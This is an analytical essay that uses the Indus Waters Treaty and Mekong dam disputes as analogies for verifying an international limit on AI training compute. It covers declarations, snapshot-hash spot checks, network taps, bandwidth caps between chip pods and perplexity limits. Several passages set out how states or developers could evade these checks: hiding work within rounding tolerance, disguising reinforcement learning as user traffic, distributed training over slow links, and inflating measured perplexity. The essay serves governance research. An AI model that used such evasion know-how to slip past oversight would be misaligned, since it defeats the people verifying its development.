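| Notice of a new Indian hydroelectric plant on the western rivers | River data, design, capacity and planned operation | At least six months before construction |

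Either state can ask to receive the figures daily, because figures that arrive three months late are good enough for checking accounts but don't help an engineer who has to set a canal gate tomorrow. It can also request other data on the rivers or on how canals and reservoirs are run, and the other state must supply whatever it has. If a state wants a gauge at a site on the other's territory that has none, it can offer to pay for one, though the other may decline on practical grounds. The same offer would suit an agreement on compute, because a government that pays for the other's meters removes one excuse for not installing them.

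The treaty's general rule on new works sets a weak condition for giving notice. A state must give notice of a work that interferes with the waters only if it believes the work would materially affect the other state. Otherwise, it need only supply data on request, and the other state is unlikely to request data about a canal it doesn't know exists.

India has no such discretion over hydroelectric plants on the western rivers. Pakistan has three months after receiving the plans to object in writing, and if it doesn't, it is taken to have consented. India then has at least three more months to change the design before construction starts. A compute agreement should copy this version and use a trigger that anyone can measure, such as a data centre's power supply, because governments would keep disagreeing about whether a new data centre "materially affects" a rival.

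India's notice must include river flows, the plant's generating capacity, the calculations for its working reservoir and the expected daily and weekly changes in the water passing through the turbines. The Court of Arbitration's *Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) repeats an earlier ruling that India must also explain how it calculated the permitted storage. The judges were most concerned about the forecast of electricity demand, because Pakistan might suspect India of adjusting it to justify a larger reservoir. They suggested that India could send data on the grid the plant would serve, although the treaty doesn't expressly require this. A developer's forecast of how many FLOP a training run will need invites similar suspicion, and would be of little use without the figures it was based on.

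### Why warnings are easier to keep up

When India put the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance, it halted the routine exchange and stopped sending Pakistan nearly all data, but it still sent flood alerts through its diplomatic missions on humanitarian grounds. ISSRA's *Implementing the Indus Water Treaty’s Data-Exchange Regime*, from an institute at Pakistan's National Defence University, argues that this appears to break the treaty, because compliance depends on the channel and frequency as well as the content. Under the treaty, the channel is the two commissioners. This matters somewhat in practice, because an alert sent through an embassy must still reach the engineers who operate the barrages.

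A hostile state has good reasons to keep sending flood warnings. Without them, civilians could drown, and the state that kept silent would get the blame. A warning also reveals little, because the flood will soon pass Pakistan's own gauges. India was also in the habit of sharing flood data. For years before the abeyance, it had sent the data from 1 July to 10 October as what it called a gesture of goodwill.

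For AI, the equivalent might be a warning that someone has stolen a dangerous model, or that a system is attacking computer networks and its developer cannot stop it. The humanitarian reason still applies, but the point about secrecy only partly holds, because the warning may reveal a failure that nobody abroad would otherwise have discovered. The duty to warn should therefore be narrow. A flood warning gives the water's expected height and arrival time without explaining how the dam works. An AI warning could identify the systems at risk and how to respond without describing the model.

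### The logbook order

Pakistan wanted the Court of Arbitration to see the logbooks of Baglihar and Kishanganga, two Indian hydroelectric plants in Kashmir. The logbooks record how the operators used the water stored behind the dams. Pakistan argued that India had exaggerated how it would run its plants in order to justify more pondage, the small store of water that such plants may keep. If the operators had used only a fraction of that store, Pakistan's argument would be much stronger.

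Pakistan already had copies of the logbooks. In a parallel case, India had given the neutral expert the Kishanganga logbook in July 2024 and the Baglihar logbook in January 2025, but the expert's confidentiality rules prevented Pakistan from passing them on. On 29 January 2026, the Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 19* (2026) gave India until 9 February to produce the logbooks or say that it disagreed about which documents the order covered.

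India, which has refused to take part in the arbitration, missed the deadline, according to unnamed sources in Aaj TV's *Indus Waters Treaty*. Indian officials told News Arena India that the treaty was in abeyance and that India was "not bound to respond". They called the request a tactic to make India look engaged. India objected to the body requesting the records. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the refusal, because Pakistan had already seen them. If a compute agreement allowed only one body to receive records, a state could likewise withhold them by disputing that body's authority.

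A tribunal has several ways to deal with missing records. Under the treaty, this tribunal can demand documents and take "formal note" of a refusal, though such a note achieves little. It could also order Pakistan to hand over its copies, or draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have damaged the party withholding them. That assumption is reasonable when a party has no other motive for silence, but India had an obvious one.

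The Court did not need the inference in the end. The order to India had failed, but Pakistan had a second copy of the logbooks. By 5 March the neutral expert had agreed to let Pakistan disclose them if they stayed confidential. The judges admitted them on 12 March, and Pakistan filed them with its analysis four days later, five weeks after India's deadline.

The logbooks settled less than Pakistan had hoped. The Court of Arbitration noted in its award of 15 May that nobody had supplied figures for the water flowing into the two reservoirs during the period, and that the surveys of the reservoir beds were coarse. Pakistan had also measured the use of storage in different ways in different places. Suppose a reservoir begins the week with 10 million cubic metres, rises to 12 million, falls to 7 million and ends at 9 million. The operators used 3 million if use is measured from the starting volume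 to the lowest, or 5 million if it is measured from the highest volume to the lowest. Subtracting the week's net fall of 1 million, as Pakistan did, reduces these figures to 2 million and 4 million. The same logbook can therefore give four figures for storage use, the largest of which is two and a half times the smallest.

The judges said that the data raised "considerable questions and concerns" about the size of the reservoirs, but they reached no conclusion on how much storage India had used. They were interpreting a general rule and left the individual plants for later. An agreement that requires operating logs should therefore also specify the method of calculation and list the other measurements needed to interpret the logs. For compute, these would include the number of chips that ran the logged jobs.

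The judges were firmer about records that India might withhold in future. Pakistan had asked at the hearing for a presumption that a design breaks the treaty if India fails to supply the supporting information. The judges reached much the same result through the burden of proof. Because India wants to build, it must show that the storage complies, and it fails to do so if it supplies nothing. The judges don't have to guess what a missing document contains. This works better for compute than an adverse inference would, because logs can go missing when a disk fails or a company closes. Inspectors could class a training run as unverified without accusing anyone of hiding a breach, and the agreement could set the consequences.

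### Prior consultation on the Mekong

The four members of the Mekong River Commission must do more than notify each other about dams on the river's main stem. Under their 1995 agreement and their 2003 procedures, a government that plans such a dam must submit it to the other three for prior consultation, which normally lasts six months. The commission's staff review the design, the neighbours comment, and all four governments try to agree, but none has a veto.

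Laos was the first to use the procedure, when it submitted the 1,285-megawatt Xayaburi dam in September 2010. By the time officials from the four countries met the following April, reporters had found workers building access roads near the site. Laos considered the consultation finished. Its neighbours wanted more time, and Vietnam proposed a ten-year halt to dams on the main river. The officials referred the question to ministers, who agreed in December 2011 that the river needed further study. Laos formally started construction in November 2012, and the plant began operating commercially in 2019.

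Consultation did not stop the dam, but it let foreign engineers see the design while changes were still possible, and the developer altered the fish passages and sediment outlets. The procedure's main weakness was that it gave nobody the authority to decide whether the consultation had ended. On the Indus, a neutral expert or a court can decide such disputes. The access roads exposed another weakness, since a government that has already spent money on a site is less likely to abandon it.

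A compute agreement could avoid both problems by naming the person who rules on objections and defining the first act of construction. Connecting a large power supply would be a better marker than installing chips, which happens late and takes little time. With the figures used earlier, a site would need about 32,000 chips to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and at 1.4 kilowatts each they would draw about 45 megawatts. Requiring notice of any new data centre with a connection above 40 megawatts would cover such sites. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the draw would be about 4.5 megawatts, and a notice threshold that low would also cover many ordinary server halls.

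### China's gauges and the satellite dispute

China built a series of large dams on the upper Mekong, which it calls the Lancang. Under a 2002 agreement, it sent the commission rainfall and water-level data from two stations in Yunnan, but only during the flood season. Downstream forecasters could use these figures, but they did not cover the dry months, when water from the reservoirs makes up much more of the river. In 2020 China agreed to send data year-round, starting that November.

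That April, Alan Basist and Claude Williams of Eyes on Earth, an American company, had published a study, with US government funding, of how high the river would have been without the dams. Satellites that detect natural microwave radiation can estimate how wet the ground is, because wet soil emits less of it than dry soil. Basist and Williams compared the wetness of the upper basin with the river level at Chiang Saen, in northern Thailand, during years before China had filled its largest reservoirs. They used that relationship to predict later levels, and attributed the difference between prediction and measurement mainly to the dams. In the wet season of 2019, the upper basin had been about as wet as usual or wetter, but the river at Chiang Saen was extremely low, and they concluded that China had held water back.

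Chinese researchers replied that the 2019 drought had natural causes and that the reservoirs helped by releasing stored water in dry periods. The commission's secretariat also pointed to a late, weak monsoon and asked China for more data. Other hydrologists questioned the statistical model, which used a single gauge and an index of surface wetness to represent a huge mountain basin with snow and groundwater.

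Even with these objections, the study is reasonable evidence that dams changed the river at Chiang Saen, near the Chinese border. It is much weaker evidence that they caused the drought in Cambodia and Vietnam, because China's part of the basin supplies only about a sixth of the Mekong's total flow. China may have released year-round data partly because of the study, since outsiders were by then publishing estimates that China could answer only with its own figures. The timing fits, but the drought and diplomacy also gave China reasons to release the data.

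Later satellite work measured the reservoirs more directly. From December 2020 the Mekong Dam Monitor, a project of the Stimson Center and Eyes on Earth, published weekly estimates of reservoir levels from optical and radar images. Radar is useful during the monsoon because it works through cloud. Analysts trace the water's edge and compare it with an elevation map of the valley to find the water level. The SWOT satellite, which NASA and the French space agency launched in December 2022, can measure the height of the water surface directly.

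The change in storage is roughly the reservoir's surface area multiplied by the change in its level. If a reservoir of 300 square kilometres falls by 2 metres in 30 days, it has lost

300,000,000 m² × 2 m = 600 million m³,

or an average of about 230 cubic metres per second more than flowed in. An error of half a metre in the level would change the result by a quarter. That is too rough for dividing a river under a treaty, but good enough to show whether a large dam is filling or emptying.

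At the start of January 2021, the flow from Jinghong, the lowest of China's large dams on the main river, dropped by about half. The monitor reported the drop before China notified its neighbours, and China then explained that it was doing maintenance on the power grid. Routine data from two gauges had not warned the neighbours of the planned reduction.

### What a declaration of a training run would contain

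No treaty prescribes a form for declaring a training run. Baker and colleagues describe the information that inspectors would ultimately need as the models, data and code that the developer used, so that they can run tests on them. Adding the basic facts about the machine gives a declaration like this:

| Declared item | How another state might check it |
|---|---|
| Site, operator, number and type of chips | Chip ledger and visits |
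| Start and end dates | Power readings |
| Total FLOP and number format | Calculation from chips, time and share of peak speed |
| Training program and data | Repeating samples of the run |
| Finished model and safety-test results | Repeating the tests on that same model |

European Union law already requires something similar of companies. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The Commission can then ask questions, but the company itself counts the FLOP, and a rival government would not accept a figure produced that way.

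A practical rule would require long notice for the data centre, a short declaration before each training run and a corrected one after it. The six months' notice that India owes for a dam would be absurd for a run that lasts 90 days, and developers also change their plans during a run when the results disappoint or hardware fails. The Indus treaty requires India to state the flow through a new plant both "initially and ultimately", which makes it harder to describe a large project as a small one. A data centre's owner should likewise have to declare the full power supply planned for the site, including later phases.

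Companies would resist disclosure because the training program and data contain much of what makes their models better than their competitors'. Even the start date and size of a training run would help a rival guess when the next model will come out. Governments would also worry about theft and about revealing how much computing power their armed forces and intelligence agencies could use. River figures are less sensitive, partly because the downstream state can measure much of the flow itself.

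The Court of Arbitration kept the logbooks from the public but let both governments use them. This arrangement would not adequately protect AI models, because the other government may be the party the owner fears most. Inspectors need a check whose result they can trust without being given the model.

### Checking a run without seeing the model

One approach that Baker and colleagues describe repeats samples of the declared work and then checks that the work adds up to the total that the chips could have done. In its simplest form it has four steps:

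1. During training, the developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the model.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose some intervals at random.
3. The developer loads the snapshots, program and data for those intervals into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides physically guard.
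4. The cluster repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved snapshot. Only the verdict, match or no match, leaves the room.

The hashes commit the developer to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. As with counting chips, a modest sample is enough. If 2% of the intervals are false, 150 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval.

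Shorter intervals between snapshots make checks faster but require more storage. If the developer divided a 90-day run into 1,000 intervals, 150 checks would repeat 15% of the training, which would take 1,350 days on a trusted cluster a hundredth as fast as the original. With 100,000 intervals, the same number of checks would repeat only 0.15% of the run and take 13.5 days. But if each snapshot took up 10 terabytes, storage would rise from 10,000 terabytes to a million.

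The match may also be inexact, because large groups of chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then produces slightly different results. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat may be able to use to hide violations. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to defeat partial repetition is an open research problem.

A perfect match would still leave open whether the chips did other work at the same time. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, could help to estimate the total amount of computing for comparison with the declared amount. This brings back the uncertain share of peak speed. If the 100,000 chips in the earlier example achieved 40% of their peak and the developer declared 30%, the difference over 90 days would be

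100,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nearly eight training runs of 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore call for better ways to estimate the highest share a given job could achieve and the power it would use. The sensors could fit existing data centres, but someone still has to design or select suitable ones, along with enclosures that reveal tampering.

Another method uses network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips. A large training run spreads the model over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. Both sides first examine the tap's design and agree to trust it. The tap then copies the traffic, including the small programs that the chips run, and a trusted cluster checks whether the declared job accounts for everything recorded. As with repetition, the inspectors learn whether the check passed but don't see the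 recorded data.

Taps could catch undeclared work that a sample of snapshots would miss, and engineers could add some versions to chips already in use. Baker and colleagues caution that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Researchers also have to show that the recorded traffic can establish that a cluster ran only the declared job. A tap that copies everything would be a very effective spying device if one side secretly altered it, so inspecting the tap matters as much as its readings.

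The chip could instead keep the record itself. It would start only with approved software (secure boot) and log traces of its activity for confidential analysis. Confidential Computing, which protects a program and its data during processing, would keep the contents hidden. Versions of these features are already common because they improve ordinary cybersecurity. They are much harder to use between rival states, because China would have to trust chips designed by American companies and the United States would have to believe that China had not modified them. Baker and colleagues say that states may need to replace insecure chips, and that researchers still lack a reliable way to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

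Each of these methods could in principle verify compliance alone if fully developed, but Baker and colleagues recommend combining them so that if one fails, another may still work. The logbook episode supports this advice, since the Court could obtain the records only because they existed somewhere outside India's control. Developers could create a similar safeguard by depositing hashes of their records abroad every day during a run. A government could still refuse to open the records afterwards, but it could not change them without detection.

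Sharing operating records can only be a longer-term aim for a compute agreement. A river commission can manage with a spreadsheet and two engineers who know the river, but a compute agreement would need equipment that rivals trust, and no finished version existed in mid-2025. The owner of the compute would also have to allow the equipment in.

### Reservoirs and roofs

Satellites can monitor a reservoir much better than a data centre, because the visible surface of the water shrinks as its level falls. A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a prohibited model, serving customers or sitting in boxes. Heat from the roof and cooling equipment may show that the building is in use, but training and serving customers both produce heat.

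Images can still set an upper limit on how many chips a site runs. If the visible cooling equipment could remove at most 140 megawatts of heat, and each chip with its share of the servers produced 1.4 kilowatts, the site could run no more than about 100,000 chips at once. Better chips would do more work with the same power, so inspectors would have to revise any conversion from megawatts to FLOP with each generation. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their main verification methods, which seems right.

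Satellites help most during construction. A large data centre needs cleared land, foundations, a substation and cooling plant, which take months to build and are visible from above. If a government has promised notice of every site above a certain power supply, other states can ask about any specific site it failed to announce. Small sites could still go unnoticed, as they could with grid data.

Dams have the same advantage. On 31 August 2026, the Court of Arbitration barred India from pouring concrete above specified levels at the Ratle plant in Kashmir until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the plant's design (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026, *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*). India rejected the ruling. It can withhold its logbooks, but it would find it much harder to hide continued construction of the dam.

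## Limits on what a facility is built to do

The construction of the Ratle dam matters to Pakistan because the finished dam will determine how much water India can control for decades. The Indus treaty therefore restricts how India builds and runs run-of-river plants. A conduct limit governs how the operator uses the equipment. Each week India must release as much water as the river brought to the dam, and each day, with some exceptions, it must release between 30% and 130% of that day's inflow. A design limit governs the equipment itself, so that the dam cannot hold back much water whatever the operator decides.

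An operator can break a conduct limit in minutes by closing a gate, and Pakistan finds out when the water doesn't arrive. Breaking a design limit takes months or years of building, which gives Pakistan time to object. But a design limit also rules out harmless uses of the forbidden equipment.

### The height of an opening

An operator can release only the water above the lowest opening in the dam. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres, of which the top 10 million are the permitted pondage. If no opening lies much below the pondage, the operator can release little more than those 10 million. A large gate near the riverbed would allow the release of nearly all 100 million. With such a gate, India could send a flood downstream and then hold back much of the river while the reservoir refilled.

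Pakistan had seen its canals run dry in April 1948 and wanted dams that could not cut off its water. The Court of Arbitration (2025) found in its award of 8 August that this made the limits on openings "of central significance" in the negotiations. It considered them far more important than the limits on pondage and on the height of the wall, which affect only the upper part of the reservoir.

| Part of the dam | Starting point | Exception |
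|---|---|---|
| Outlets below the pondage | None | If sediment or another technical purpose makes one necessary: smallest size, highest position |
| Spillway for floods | No gates | If the site makes gates necessary: bottom of the gates as high as possible |
| Turbine intakes | Highest possible level | Lower if accepted practice for such a plant calls for it |
| Freeboard (wall above the full water level) | Only what the dam's safety requires | None |

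These rules make it harder for India to manage silt. Himalayan rivers carry a lot of it, and engineers often like deep outlets because the outlets can flush it out. The judges held that India must apply the treaty's restrictions first and follow best engineering practice only within them. Higher construction costs do not make a gated spillway "necessary", and a wide spillway with shallow gates is normally better than a narrow one with deep gates.

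The freeboard rule forbids works "capable" of raising the water above its permitted level. The judges took this to cover what an operator could readily do at any time in the future, whatever India intends when the plant opens. That makes an inspector's job easier, because an engineer can measure the structure without having to judge India's intentions.

### Baglihar

Pondage lets a plant save water overnight and use it when people want electricity in the evening. The treaty caps it at twice the pondage required for "firm power", which is the power the plant can produce from a historically low flow called the minimum mean discharge. The treaty gives no formula for the pondage required, and the two governments calculated very different figures for Baglihar, a 450-megawatt plant on the Chenab.

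After years of failed talks, Pakistan asked the World Bank in January 2005 to appoint a neutral expert. The Indian Embassy's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert* lists Pakistan's objections. Pakistan argued that the site did not need a gated spillway, and that if it did, the gates were too low. It also argued that the turbine intakes were too low and that India's design flood and freeboard were excessive. India had calculated a pondage of 37.5 million cubic metres, compared with Pakistan's 6.22 million.

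The expert was Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer who taught in Lausanne. Water Power Magazine reports that he held five rounds of talks with both sides and visited the site with them. On 12 February 2007 he set the pondage at 32.56 million cubic metres, which was 13% less than India wanted and more than five times Pakistan's figure. Business Recorder's *Baglihar Dam and Hydroelectric Project* reports that he found neither government's figure consistent with the treaty, and that he judged India's intakes too low. He had the intakes raised and the freeboard reduced, but he accepted a gated spillway because of the river's large floods and heavy sediment.

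The two governments had calculated different things. Pakistan's figure fits a formula that it later put to the Court of Arbitration:

maximum pondage (million m³) = 0.0432 × minimum mean discharge (m³ per second)

The factor represents twelve hours of flow, so a discharge of 144 cubic metres per second gives 6.22 million cubic metres. At that discharge, India's figure equals three days of flow and Lafitte's about 2.6 days. Pakistan's formula uses only the river's flow, while the treaty defines pondage by how the plant's load, the demand for its electricity, changes over the day and the week. Lafitte's report included daily demand curves from India's northern grid, and accounting for load brought his figure much closer to India's.

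Both governments claimed to have won. Pakistan's water minister told a press conference that the design violated the treaty (Business Recorder, *Baglihar dam design violates treaty*, 2007). India said the changes arose from calculations, according to a US diplomatic cable that Dawn published. India had the better claim. Pakistan won a smaller pondage, but India kept the gated spillway, whose openings matter more for control of the river.

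The cable also concluded, prematurely, that India was now free to go ahead with other projects. In 2025 the judges held that a neutral expert's decision binds the two states only for the plant in question and sets no precedent for other plants.

### A load chosen to inflate storage

Pakistan proposed its formula based on the river alone again in the arbitration, and the judges rejected it by four votes to one. One reason was that the formula would make the daily release limits almost redundant. At the minimum flow, India may hold back up to 70% of a day's water, but a reservoir of the size Pakistan proposed could hold only 50%. Pakistan's past practice also counted against the formula. When India gave notice of its first two plants in 1968, Pakistan's commissioner, who had helped to negotiate the treaty, insisted on using the "actual load curve".

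The judges conceded that a formula leaves less to discretion. If pondage depends on load, a builder can get a larger reservoir by forecasting a load that would require one. The following figures are illustrative and assume a minimum flow of 100 cubic metres per second.

| Forecast operation | Storage needed (million m³) | Maximum pondage, twice that (million m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours every day, at 200 m³ per second | 4.3 | 8.6 |
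| 4 hours every day, at 600 m³ per second | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 2 days at 30 m³ per second, then 5 days at 128 | 12.1 | 24.2 |

All three schedules use the same amount of water each week and stay within the release limits, yet the last allows nearly three times as much pondage as the first. The last schedule would suit a grid that needed very little power for two days a week. Even if the real grid has no such pattern, the builder can forecast one, get approval for the larger reservoir and then run the plant normally. The extra storage could still be used to hold back the river. Oversized turbines have a similar effect because they let the plant use the same water in fewer hours, as in the second row.

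In its unanimous award of 15 May, the Court of Arbitration (2026) held that India must base pondage on a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection of both installed capacity, meaning the size of the turbines, and load. The projection must match how India will actually run the plant, and India may not choose it to inflate the storage. Installed capacity must fit the river data for the site, and load must fit the needs of the grid. The Court also held that obeying the release limits is not enough to justify a load, which rules out the last row in the table.

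They also provided a shortcut, under which the projected load is presumed to comply if the plant generates at times of peak demand and spreads its output over the week in line with the grid's demand. India can depart from that pattern if it supplies data to justify doing so. The calculation must also allow for any minimum flow needed to prevent significant environmental harm downstream, unless separate works below the dam even out the flow.

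This compromise is sensible when judges are available to apply it. Rivals who do not accept a common judge would probably do better with a crude formula, even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

### Slow links between chips

A cap on the FLOP in a training run is a conduct limit, because the same chips could later exceed it. A design limit would let a cluster serve users but make it very slow at training large models. It would rely on the difference in how much data the chips must exchange for each task. In a large training run, thousands of chips share corrections to the model every few seconds. Inference, or running a finished model for users, needs far fewer chips, and only the users' text and the replies have to pass in and out of them.

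Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. They work through an example with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters (internal numbers). In ordinary training, each pod would send a two-byte correction for every parameter each 6.2 seconds:

405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 gigabytes per second.

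A pod serving text would handle about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, at 17 bits each:

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much data as serving text. Developers could narrow the gap by sharing corrections a hundred times less often and compressing them a hundredfold. Training would then need 13.1 megabytes per second, about 150 times as much as serving text. Scher and Thiergart's illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes per second would still make this training about a hundred times too slow.

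Inspectors could check the cables and switches with visits and cameras, without seeing the model or its data. A wireless connection as fast as a 5G phone's could let a pod join a training run, so inspectors would also have to prevent hidden radio links, perhaps by enclosing each pod in a metal cage. Scher and Thiergart expect engineers could have the equipment ready in less than two years.

At 125 kilobytes per second, however, loading the model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a switch that opens the fast link occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Like a gated spillway, the switch has a legitimate purpose, but the design limit does not apply while the link is open, so inspectors must watch what passes through. Following the Indus treaty's order of questions, negotiators could first require the owner to show that models could not be loaded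 another way, such as from sealed drives under supervision, and then allow the smallest opening that does the job.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft treaty to include such limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its thresholds are low by current standards:

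| Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^22 FLOP | Report the training run in advance and obtain approval |
| More than 10^23 FLOP | No further training of this size on models that predate the agreement |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | No training runs |
| More than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent | Keep the cluster in a declared, monitored facility |

The limit on unmonitored chips is a design limit. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. An owner cannot avoid the rule by spreading chips over several buildings, because machines with more than 25 gigabits per second between them count as one cluster. The 25-gigabit threshold only determines which chips to count together. Scher and Thiergart's limit on bandwidth between pods is 25,000 times lower.

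Within declared facilities, Article VII would let the coalition's technical body restrict the links between chips, the chips' speed and memory bandwidth, and the precision of their arithmetic. If the body still could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements and finds limits on links in five of them, but limits on speed or precision in only two.

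Manufacturers could also build limits into the chip, so that it blocks unlicensed work or shuts down on command. Scher and colleagues expect that developing versions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. These limits would be harder to remove than a slow cable, but the chip's owner would have to trust whoever held the shutdown key.

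### Where slow links fall short

A government that left the agreement could replace the slow cables with fast ones. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that being able to swap cables is useful if the rules change but makes the limit easy to abandon. A dam is much harder to alter, because cutting a new outlet deep in the concrete is a major construction project. Slow cables would therefore give other states less warning than the Indus limits give Pakistan.

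Ordinary customers would also lose some services. Images and video take up far more data than text, so a limit set for text might stop a pod from generating them. Exempting some pods would solve this, but a state could exaggerate how many video pods it needs, much as it could inflate a load forecast, and use their faster links for training.

Distributed training is a more serious technical problem, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart already allow for a 10,000-fold reduction. They also consider splitting a model by layers, with each pod handling one part and passing intermediate results to the next. Even allowing generously for compression, they estimate their limit would make such training about 2,000 times slower than Llama's. That margin is comfortable for now, but a treaty would need a procedure for lowering the limit.

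Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the idea, because much of it looks like ordinary use. The model attempts many tasks, which is inference, then a program scores the attempts and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. The initial training described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. The main reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, which is more than twice as many chip-days. During reinforcement learning, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips made attempts for every chip that updated the model. Inference therefore took up more than half of the total chip time across the two stages.

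About 1,600 to 2,100 chips updated the model, too many to fit in one pod of 128, so slow links between pods would still hinder the updates. The chips making attempts also need regular copies of the updated model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a model of 62 gigabytes. Sending it once at 125 kilobytes per second would take 5.7 days, which is too slow for most training schedules.

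The same paper offers a way round this. Many adjustments in reinforcement learning are too small to change the stored 16-bit number, so the developer can send only the numbers that changed without losing information. If this made each update a hundred times smaller, sending it would take 83 minutes. *ECHO-2* (2026) spreads the work out further by updating the model in one place while scattered machines, which may use a slightly outdated copy, make the attempts. In experiments, this cut costs while maintaining the quality of learning. Neither paper tested its method against the 125-kilobyte limit, but both weaken the assumption that slow links prevent training.

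Inspectors might still recognise reinforcement learning from its traffic. Gholipour et al. (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that it often runs on the same software as services for users. But its tasks arrive in batches that the trainer controls, and many recur from one round to the next, while requests from real users are less regular. A state could hide this pattern by mixing training tasks with real requests, so the pattern would be a reason to ask questions rather than proof of a breach.

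Another option is to record the data entering and leaving a facility. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this at the data centre's connection to the outside world. The record could help reveal model updates arriving from elsewhere, but it would miss traffic between pods in the same building. Hidden clusters would also remain a problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inference needs relatively few chips, so checks on how chips are used give high confidence only if they cover virtually every relevant cluster.

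Link limits are therefore worth having because they would slow the largest conventional training runs. They would do much less to slow a state that relied on reinforcement learning and updated the model on a small hidden cluster.

### Which quantity to limit

Even a perfectly enforced FLOP limit would weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They would rather limit ability itself, but say that nobody can confidently predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do.

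OpenAI's leaders proposed a different measure in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal is for AI companies, but states could consider the same measure.

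Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity would reflect improvements from better algorithms. Developers can also forecast it fairly well from smaller training runs, which would help with advance approval.

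However, perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity would probably push companies to use more reinforcement learning.

Developers could also game the measure. Suppose a model gives every correct next word a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Its developer adds a step that halves all the probabilities and spreads the remainder evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The measured perplexity rises to about 4, but the ranking of the words is unchanged, so a user who always takes the most likely word gets the same answers. Inspectors who could examine the whole program would catch the added step, but a developer could instead train the model to produce the lower probabilities itself, which would be harder to detect.

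An inflated load forecast exploits the same weakness, since in both cases the party under the limit supplies a number that decides how much it may build. The load forecast is easier to check, because electricity demand exists whether or not India builds the dam, and Pakistan can compare the forecast with the grid's records. There is no such independent record for a model's perplexity, so inspectors would have to test the model in the form its developer actually uses, on text the developer has not seen.

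The judges' shortcut for load would be more useful if applied to the links between chips. An agreement could presume that a cluster is for serving users if its pods and links match a standard layout and its traffic rises and falls with customer demand. An owner who wanted faster links for video would have to show that customers want video, just as India must justify an unusual load.

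## Settling disputes through commissions, experts and courts

When a builder forecasts an unusual load, someone has to judge whether the forecast is honest. The Indus treaty has three bodies that can judge such matters, and since 2016 India and Pakistan have disagreed about which one should rule on two Indian dams.

### Questions, differences and disputes

Article IX of *The Indus Waters Treaty* takes a disagreement through up to three stages and gives it a new name at each:

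1. Either side raises a "question" about the treaty's meaning, or about a fact that might amount to a breach. The two commissioners examine it and try to agree.
2. If they fail, the question becomes a "difference". Either commissioner can then ask for a neutral expert, provided he believes the matter is on the treaty's list of 23 technical subjects. The design of a run-of-river plant is on the list.
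3. A difference that is not on the list, or that the expert thinks he should not decide, becomes a "dispute". The commissioners report it to their governments, and either government can invite the other to negotiate. If it expects the talks to fail, or the other side stalls for a month, it can demand a Court of Arbitration.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Effect of its decisions |
|---|---|---|
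| Permanent Indus Commission | Each government appoints one commissioner | None unless both agree |
| Neutral expert | Both governments or, if they cannot agree, the World Bank | Final on the particular matter, even for a Court of Arbitration |
| Court of Arbitration | Each government appoints two arbitrators; outsiders can appoint the other three | Final for that dispute |

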